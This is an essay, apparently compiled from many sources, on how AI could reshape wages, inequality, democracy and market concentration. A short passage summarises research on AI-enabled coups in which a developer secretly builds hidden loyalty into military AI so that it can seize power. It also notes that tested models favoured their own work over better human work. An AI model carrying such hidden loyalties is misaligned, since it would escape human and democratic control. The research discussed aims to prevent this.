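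Some equipment was much harder to reproduce. A good workshop could build a spinning machine from a remembered design, but a rival to Britain's cable network needed ships, landing sites and enough traffic to pay for them. Advanced chips are also hard to reproduce. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it has never had permission to sell them to China. But building these machines depends partly on knowledge that engineers can take with them when they leave. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

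If Ding is right, a shortage of chips could matter more for using AI than for inventing it. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies. Chip controls might therefore hold back China's economy even if its best models stay only months behind. Falling prices would reduce this effect. The council reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, so a country short of chips could soon afford to run today's models widely, though perhaps not the newer models its rivals would be using by then. Control over chips also gives power to the companies that supply them.

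Most countries make neither the leading AI models nor the chips they run on. Reddy warns that these countries could become "model-takers", dependent on foreign suppliers who can withdraw access in a dispute, and advises them to use several suppliers and keep some computing capacity of their own or with allies. Open-weight models give them more protection than telegraph users had, because a foreign government could cut a cable but can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded. Running the model still takes computers and electricity. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use in 2024, partly because they lacked electricity.

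## Will AI remove the need for human work?

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others that people did better. Power looms needed workers to tie broken threads, and mainframes needed programmers. AI, with robots for physical work, might eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people can. That could reduce both what people earn and the leverage they get from their work, though people could also lose that leverage while becoming richer.

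### Higher wages, less leverage

Much depends on how easily machines substitute for people (the elasticity of substitution, which Allen put at only about 0.2 for Britain in 1810). A standard production function, with equal weights on machines and labour, shows why it matters:

y = [½k^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here y is output per worker, k is machines per worker and σ is the elasticity. Suppose k rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, then y = (½√k + ½)², so output per worker rises from 1 to 30.25. Labour's share of income is the second term in the bracket divided by the whole bracket, so it falls from 50% to about 9% (0.5/5.5). But the wage, which is labour's share times output per worker, rises 5.5-fold, from 0.5 to 2.75.

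If σ is 0.5, extra machines add little without extra people. Labour's share rises to 99%, but output only doubles, so the wage rises less than in the first case.

| Elasticity | Growth in output | Labour's share afterwards | Growth in the wage | Output lost if every worker leaves, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 99% | 3.9-fold | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 30-fold | 9% | 5.5-fold | 75%, 17% |
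| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50-fold | 1% | None | 50%, 1% |

The last column sets labour to zero in the same formula, which gives a rough measure of workers' leverage. With an elasticity of 2, workers earn far more than before, but a strike by all of them would reduce output by 17% instead of 75%. A sudden strike would probably do more damage, because firms need time to rearrange work around machines.

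More machines never reduce the wage in this formula. That is because the machines become more numerous but never learn to do anything new.

### When automation cuts wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines learn to do harder and harder tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. The model divides work into small tasks and assumes that production needs some of each. In one of their examples, there are ten machines for every worker, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, and a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. Their formula gives the following results, with output and the wage both starting at 1.

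| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation is very good for workers. Machines do the easy tasks in abundance, so the tasks that still need people limit total output and become more valuable. But workers who lose a task move into the ones that remain, and eventually so many people share so few tasks that an extra worker adds little. When 91% of the work is automated, an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine, and the wage has fallen by about 85% from its peak, even though machines still can't do the other 9%. Britain's handloom weavers went through something similar when machines took over spinning and later weaving.

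Investment can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, workers keep some scarcity value until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulate AI that automates everything within either five or twenty years, figures taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and wages collapse in both cases. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and later recover. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. Which case applies depends on how many very hard tasks there are, which nobody has measured.

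In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about pay. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He suggests that energy, logistics, policing and national security are bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are supplementary. As computing power grows without limit, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Nobody then earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. For example, if the computing power needed to do an hour of an accountant's work costs $30, the accountant can charge at most $30 an hour.

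Restrepo proves that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The workers would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Horses lost this kind of competition. They could still pull a plough, but a tractor did it for less than the cost of their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

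Restrepo's proof also uses an economy with no computing power as its "before." The workers in Korinek and Suh's example lose most of their peak wage, but they likewise end up no worse off than they would be without machines. So the two results are compatible, and neither rules out a large pay cut compared with today.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. His figures suggest this could take a long time. He puts the capacity of all today's computers at 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the world's eight billion people. But this comparison is a poor guide to timing, because software may do a job with far less computation than a brain uses.

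### Who would own the machines?

If most income goes to capital, inequality depends on who owns the capital. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated more hammers than there were workers to use them, hammers lost value and wages rose. Robots would do the work instead, so returns would no longer have to fall as capital grew. If one fortune grew two percentage points a year faster than another, the ratio between them would increase about sevenfold in a century. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up with almost everything.

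The economist Brian Albrecht, replying in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), had trouble keeping track of the separate parts of the argument, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. Wear matters for AI because chips age quickly. If the owners of machines receive 90 of every 100 units of income and workers receive 10, but 60 of the owners' 90 go to replacing old machines, only 40 units are left for anyone to spend or save, and workers have a quarter of them.

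*Dos Capital*, another reply, objects that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that property rights would last. The leverage view applies to rich people too, because an investor who does no work has no leverage, only a legal claim that whoever controls the police and the army could ignore.

Trammell and Patel, as quoted by Economic Forces, call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The tax would have to be global because otherwise owners could move their machines to a country that didn't tax them. This argument concerns the very long run. While data centres still need particular sites, power lines and customers, a large country could probably tax them by itself.

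### Jobs and pay in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to around 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies have reduced these jobs mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

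This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior office staff, whom Drago and Laine predicted companies would replace first. But the report names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also suggests that AI didn't start the decline. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT launched, when few companies had put it to serious use. A more convincing test would compare similar jobs in the same industry that differ in how much of the work AI can do.

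RAISE US has a stake in the subject because it was set up to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful but not when people blame them for unemployment, so it is hard to guess the direction of any bias.

Labour's share of income has fallen too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the US non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was mostly between 60% and 65% in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the fall came before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence about AI's effect. The measure also counts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as income, so labour's share looks smaller when companies buy more short-lived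 chips and software. A continued fall over several years, concentrated in the industries that use AI most, would be much more informative.

In direct tests on real work, AI models still fall short of human employees. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including two newer ones, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. The models often settled for their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work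 by people.

These tests are more realistic than most benchmarks, but the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation. They also don't measure how many people a firm would need. If a model does 82% of a job but its work needs checking, it may still let one employee do the work of two. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

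The consultancy McKinsey expects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Its *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven workers could move into growing work with little or no retraining. We can't learn from such a forecast whether AI will eventually do the new jobs too. But it describes a plausible decade in which employers still need most people and many individuals end up much worse off.

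### Does easy revenue weaken democracy?

If AI did replace most workers, governments could live on taxes from a few companies, much as oil states live on oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. One reason he suggested is that a government with oil money can tax people lightly, so they demand less say in how it spends. Another is that it can afford patronage and a large security force.

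Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from the other differences between countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Many of the autocracies in Ross's data were already autocracies before anyone found oil there.

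Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only around the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments nationalised the oil, the money went to rulers, and autocracies with oil became less likely to turn into democracies. This explanation fits both sets of results reasonably well, although a theory adjusted to fit the data deserves less confidence than one that predicted them. Their evidence also supports the claim that oil keeps dictators in power better than the claim that it destroys democracies.

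Botswana is a harder test than long-democratic Norway, because it became independent only in 1966 and found its first big diamond deposit the next year. It was poor, and diamonds came to provide a third or more of government revenue, yet it has held regular multi-party elections ever since. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2003) credit institutions that predate the state, including village assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. Still, one party governed for 58 years. Voters removed it in 2024, after a slump in diamond sales left the government short of money, and the party gave up power peacefully. Diamond revenue may have helped the party win elections without giving it the power to abolish them.

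The oil research suggests that the political effects of AI profits will depend on who receives them. Companies that keep the profits gain influence, while a government that takes most of them depends less on its other taxpayers. A tax on a few AI developers could therefore help create the unaccountable state that supporters of the tax fear. In 2003, the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria avoid this problem by giving its oil revenue directly to citizens. The government would then have to tax some of it back, so it would still have to justify its spending to them.

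### Police, soldiers and officials

Botswana's government still needed human police and soldiers, as every oil state has. AI could reduce that need, and China provides the best early evidence of how. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local police there bought more facial recognition technology after protests in the 2010s. People protest more in good weather, but the increase was smaller where police had already bought more of the technology, which suggests that it helped suppress protest. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

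Later AI systems can also read messages and summarise files, which lets a small staff watch many more people. This makes each loyal officer more useful to a government, but the government still needs people to make arrests.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI would matter more, because they sometimes refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. In May of that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders who obeyed. Soldiers are therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, but a ruler can't know in advance whether they will obey.

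Machines can already do some of the fighting. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots instead of infantry. Dozens of people still operated and supported the machines, and Ukraine remained severely short of soldiers. Occupying a city or policing a crowd is also harder for robots than attacking a trench.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if these limits disappeared. A head of government could order military AI systems that answered only to him, or a developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into systems that the army later bought. Either would make a coup possible without the cooperation of thousands of people. Davidson and his co-authors propose rules against AI that serves one person's interests in this way, and independent checks for hidden loyalties.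 In principle, an AI soldier could refuse illegal orders more consistently than a human one. But someone has to decide which orders it will refuse, and that person would hold much of the power that soldiers now have through their ability to refuse.

Government offices are probably easier to automate than armies. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple calculation to decide which welfare recipients had been overpaid. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, although many had worked for only part of it, and it removed most of the checks that staff used to make. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Staff objections did not stop the scheme, but a court challenge did, and the government repaid the money. Crude software was enough to remove officials' discretion, and the court challenge worked because the government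 still obeyed the courts.

### Protection without leverage

Some jobs may stay human because people want them to. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* expresses hope that people will still want things made by other people, but concedes that this might be wishful thinking. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if AI's work were sufficiently better. For example, few parents would insist on a human doctor for a sick child if an AI doctor were much better.

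Even if these jobs survived, most would give workers an income but no leverage. Restrepo defines supplementary work as work the economy can keep growing without more of, so a strike by musicians and waiters would be unpleasant but not dangerous. Judges, lawmakers and police officers do have leverage because they can refuse to approve or enforce decisions. A law that reserved those jobs for humans could preserve part of the check on power that soldiers and officials now provide, but only while the government obeyed it.

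People might also bargain over the information they produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate as groups with AI companies over the use of their work. Developers can easily replace one newspaper as a source of training data, but would struggle to replace all the newspapers in a country. This leverage would last only as long as developers needed new human information, and withholding that information would not undo what a model had already learned. Collective bargaining seems more useful for getting paid in the next few years than for protecting democracy afterwards.

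Voters may be able to protect themselves without doing any work. Most pensioners have no work to withhold, yet they do well in many democracies. Since 2011 Britain has normally raised its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, but it froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020. Older people are more likely to vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. So votes can be powerful even when employers don't need the voters, which is good evidence against the strictest version of the leverage view. But these pensioners had allies who still worked, and they lived in a country whose police and soldiers accepted election results.

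Broad ownership of capital would raise workers' incomes more directly. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, the machines earn 27.5 per worker while the wage is 2.75. A public fund that owned a tenth of the machines and divided the proceeds equally would double every worker's income. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. The richest tenth of American households now own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, so ordinary investing would not spread the gains widely by itself.

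Alaska has tried a small version of this. It saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings, and about 83% said no. But when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by half. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the money, and legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would have required.

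## Will returns to compute keep a few firms ahead?

Returns to compute are the capability or profit an AI developer gains from each additional unit of computing power. A developer that spends more on compute gets a more capable model, which may then help build the next one. Larger power stations, by contrast, made electricity cheaper but didn't change what it could do. If returns to compute are high enough, today's leading AI developers could stay ahead for longer than IBM did.

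Whether returns to compute keep a few firms ahead depends on the fixed cost of training a model, the cost of each use, how much extra compute improves a model, and how far AI speeds up AI research. These factors can have opposite effects. For example, expensive training keeps newcomers out, but if extra compute brings only small improvements, a cheaper model may be good enough for most customers.

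### Training costs and running costs

A developer pays for training once, however many people later use the model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting a finished model to a particular trade costs much less, and each use costs very little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of text from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

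Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs 10 cents to run. A developer that sells a billion tasks has an average cost of $1.10, while one that sells ten billion has an average cost of 20 cents. The larger developer can make a good profit charging 50 cents, a price at which the smaller one would lose money. But once both have trained their models, any price above 10 cents is better than no sale, so they can fall into the same kind of price war as two railroads. An open-weight model makes this worse for them, because a company that downloads one pays nothing for training and can sell tasks at 15 cents.

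How many developers can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. If customers pay $50 billion a year above running costs and a leading developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training, the market can support five developers. If that $50 billion then doubles and training costs quadruple, it can support two.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead at the time. Little more than a year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, but they still thought heavy losses could eventually drive most competitors out, as happened with online platforms. Network effects are weaker for AI models than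 for those platforms, however, because ChatGPT becomes hardly more useful to someone when a friend starts using it.

### What ten times the compute buys

Developers track training with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute would cut loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20).

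That early estimate assumed that error could fall all the way to zero. It can't, because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. Newer formulas separate this floor from the error that a better model can remove. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the number of calculations in training. Ten times the compute cuts the removable error by 30%, and about 90 times halves it.

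| Calculations in training | Removable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 |

The total still falls by only 2–3% with each tenfold increase, so the two estimates differ less than their exponents suggest. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that ignoring the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size. These formulas also only describe the models that researchers have measured, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the pattern could change at larger scales.

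Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the gains from this training follow an S-curve and eventually level off. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), this plateau usually comes so late that most developers with limited compute never reach it. A richer developer can therefore keep improving its model after others have run out of money.

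The best evidence from actual products also suggests that compute matters most for the leading models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. By their estimate, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among smaller models, a company's own methods mattered more, and some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. A clever newcomer can therefore make a good cheap model, but probably can't make the best one without a great deal of compute. The study counts only training compute, however, and some newer models also improve their answers by using more compute when they respond.

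### Small gains, large profits

A slightly more accurate model can be worth much more if a job has many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
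|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Imagine a company that runs a 100-step job 1,000 times a day and pays $20 to fix each failure. Switching from a model with 99% accuracy per step to one with 99.5% would avoid about 240 failures a day and save about $4,800. The developer of the better model could charge almost that much extra, as long as no one else offered one as good.

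Real models can correct some of their mistakes, and their accuracy can change during a task. But when Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, nearly all of them got the first step right, and the larger ones completed many more steps before failing.

It is harder to say whether customers will always pay for the better model. Gundlach and colleagues expected cheap models to catch up. They compared a developer that spends the same amount every year with a leader that increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so the cheap model keeps improving, while the leader's extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. With their figures, the gap in error peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. With an exponent close to the early estimate, the gap peaks after about ten years.

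A year later, several of the same researchers qualified this conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that cheap models eventually catch up on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. For example, a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so an expensive computer has no advantage at that task. On measures without a ceiling, such as how long a job a model can finish, the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely. Even a tiny lead can be decisive when the whole reward goes to whoever is best.

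Compute is more likely to concentrate power in contests, such as trading shares, defending computer networks and fighting wars, than in ordinary office work. In a contest, the value of a model depends on what the other side has. An invoice, by contrast, can only be transcribed so well, and many suppliers will probably be able to do it well. AI research may be a contest too, because developers compete to build the best model.

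### When AI does the research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. This increases the developer's lead, as long as further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. Railroads could use locomotives to carry rails for new track, but no railroad or power company could use its technology to design a better version of that technology.

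*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested how well AI models do part of this work, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, on eight AI research problems. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The models and 24 human experts each had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip, and only the best human attempt at each problem counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

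The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. How large a lead looks therefore depends heavily on the measure. A rival whose own models were seven months behind would get about a fifth as much out of each hour of chip time, but its final results would be only about 28% worse.

The tasks were also easier to score than much real research. The efficiency of two models roughly halved when the scoring method was withheld on four tasks, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new component in the 540 AI solutions they classified, but they found none in the human experts' solutions either. They calculate that their trend would move one forecasting model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this a naive extrapolation.

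Opus 5.5 is publicly available, so competitors can use it for research too. A feedback loop would favour one developer mainly if it kept its best model to itself. On the three-month trend, a developer that withheld its best model for three months would be twice as efficient as a rival using the latest public model. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools and requiring companies to share some research findings.

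### Who can afford to stay in front?

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Few newcomers could match even a small part of this. But the companies will still owe money on their long leases if AI revenue disappoints, and those that committed the most will have the most to pay.

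Chip supply is concentrated too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. The figure is old and leaves out the specialised chips that Google designs for itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, repeats economists' warning that a high market share doesn't by itself prove market power. Nvidia also sells to most of the leading developers, so its dominance raises their costs without necessarily favouring any one of them.

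A shortage of chips favours companies that own cloud computing services. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that such a company can reserve chips for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use. It can also rent computing power to a smaller developer while investing in that developer and competing with it.

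But no developer has stayed in first place for long. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on a widely used index on 28 October, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it in November. Google's Gemini 4 Neon then came third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but did about as well as Fable 5.2 at coding for half the cost per task.

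These changes at the top involve the same few companies. In November 2024 the top four developers on another ranking were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and three of those four held the top three places two years later. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so someone with enough money could enter the field. The rankings are good evidence against a monopoly but weaker evidence that control is spreading.

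Open-weight models put more pressure on profits. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents. If an automatic check can spot failures, a company can try Ergo first and send only the failed 35% to Opus, paying an average of 45 cents a task. Anthropic's revenue from that company would fall by 65%, even though its model was clearly better.

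Ergo's maker is one of the five big spenders, so its release spreads the use of AI more than the ability to create it. The French company Mistral is a better example of an independent challenger. In October it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, gives a more general reason to doubt that a few firms will stay ahead. He argues that central control works well for improving a known technology but badly for discovering a new one, because nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed. The Soviet Union put its microelectronics research in a planned city, Zelenograd, and fell behind Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. Japan's closely coordinated companies excelled at improving production but struggled when the important advances moved to software.

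Frey took low scores on a reasoning test as a sign that larger language models were reaching their limits, but later models have done far better on such tests. His historical evidence is more persuasive, although the transistor came out of Bell Labs while AT&T dominated the telephone system. Frey also makes a stronger case that concentration can do harm than that it will end. If three companies control most of the compute, an outsider with a better idea may still need one of them to pay for testing it at scale.

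### What a bust would leave behind

The telecommunications boom of the 1990s shows that investors can lose money on something useful. Capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to figures Marciniak cites. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but Kshirsagar points out that much of the fibre-optic cable from that decade is still in use, just as railroad track and power stations were still in use decades after those industries crashed.

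Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years, because they wear out under heavy use and newer chips soon outperform them. If $90 billion of fibre lasts 30 years, it loses about $3 billion in value a year, while $90 billion of chips that last three years loses $30 billion a year. A newcomer that bought a failed company's chips would have little time to use them, and its richest competitors would already have better ones.

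Chips probably last longer than this estimate suggests. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn still priced an hour on an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, at $2.50. An old chip can be a poor choice for training the best model and still run ordinary tasks profitably. Buildings and grid connections last much longer, and open-weight models don't wear out at all. A bust would therefore leave useful assets behind, but less per dollar spent than the railroads did.

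Short-lived chips also make a lead harder to keep. A railroad that owned the best route could hold it for decades with modest spending on repairs, whereas an AI developer that stopped buying chips would fall behind within a few years. Competitors therefore get repeated chances to catch up, although only those with a lot of money can take them.

### How fast is AI spreading?

People have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers had reached about 20% after three years. Most people already owned a device that could run AI, which gave it an advantage.

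Businesses are moving more slowly. About a quarter of American firms used AI by late 2026, up from about 17% in March, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that only 16% of employees used it every day. Many firms may be at the same stage as the factories that first used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

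Rapid adoption gives the leading developers revenue before competitors or regulators can catch up. But customers who signed up on a website can leave almost as easily, unlike farmers served by a single railroad. Leaving gets harder once a company has built its own software around a particular model. Korinek and Vipra recommend considering common technical standards for connecting to models, which would help most if adopted before companies build that software.

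### Which old remedies have a counterpart?

Railroads and electricity companies eventually had to serve customers on fair terms at regulated prices. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the most advanced AI developers similarly, with rules on price, quality and access. Price rules would be the hardest to apply, because AI prices have been falling so fast that a price a regulator approved after a year of hearings could be nine times too high when it took effect. Equal treatment is easier to require, because no one has to calculate a fair price. Such a rule could forbid favours like the early access to GPT-4 that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, which gave them a head start over their competitors.

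Separating infrastructure from services would follow the Hepburn Act's limits on railroads that carried their own goods. The strictest version would bar companies that rent out computing power from selling AI models. This would remove a conflict of interest but could raise costs, since Google gains from designing its chips and models together. A narrower rule would bar cloud companies from using what they learn about their customers to compete with them.

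These rules would have to cover more than ordinary mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology, without buying the company.

Compulsory licensing worked well for Bell Labs' patents, and a government could similarly make AI developers publish their methods or release their models after a delay. Requiring release after a year would change little now, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The rule would matter more if that gap widened. Publishing methods would help competitors sooner, but only if they had the compute to use them. Releasing a model also carries a risk that licensing a transistor patent did not, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

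The counterpart to public power supply would be government data centres that universities and small companies could use. These would help researchers who now depend on the companies whose models they study. But chips need replacing much sooner than power lines. A rural cooperative could borrow once for a line that would serve its members for decades. If chips last three years, a public data centre with $3 billion of them would need about $1 billion a year just to replace them. A legislature would have to approve that money repeatedly, often against the wishes of companies that would rather sell the computing power themselves.
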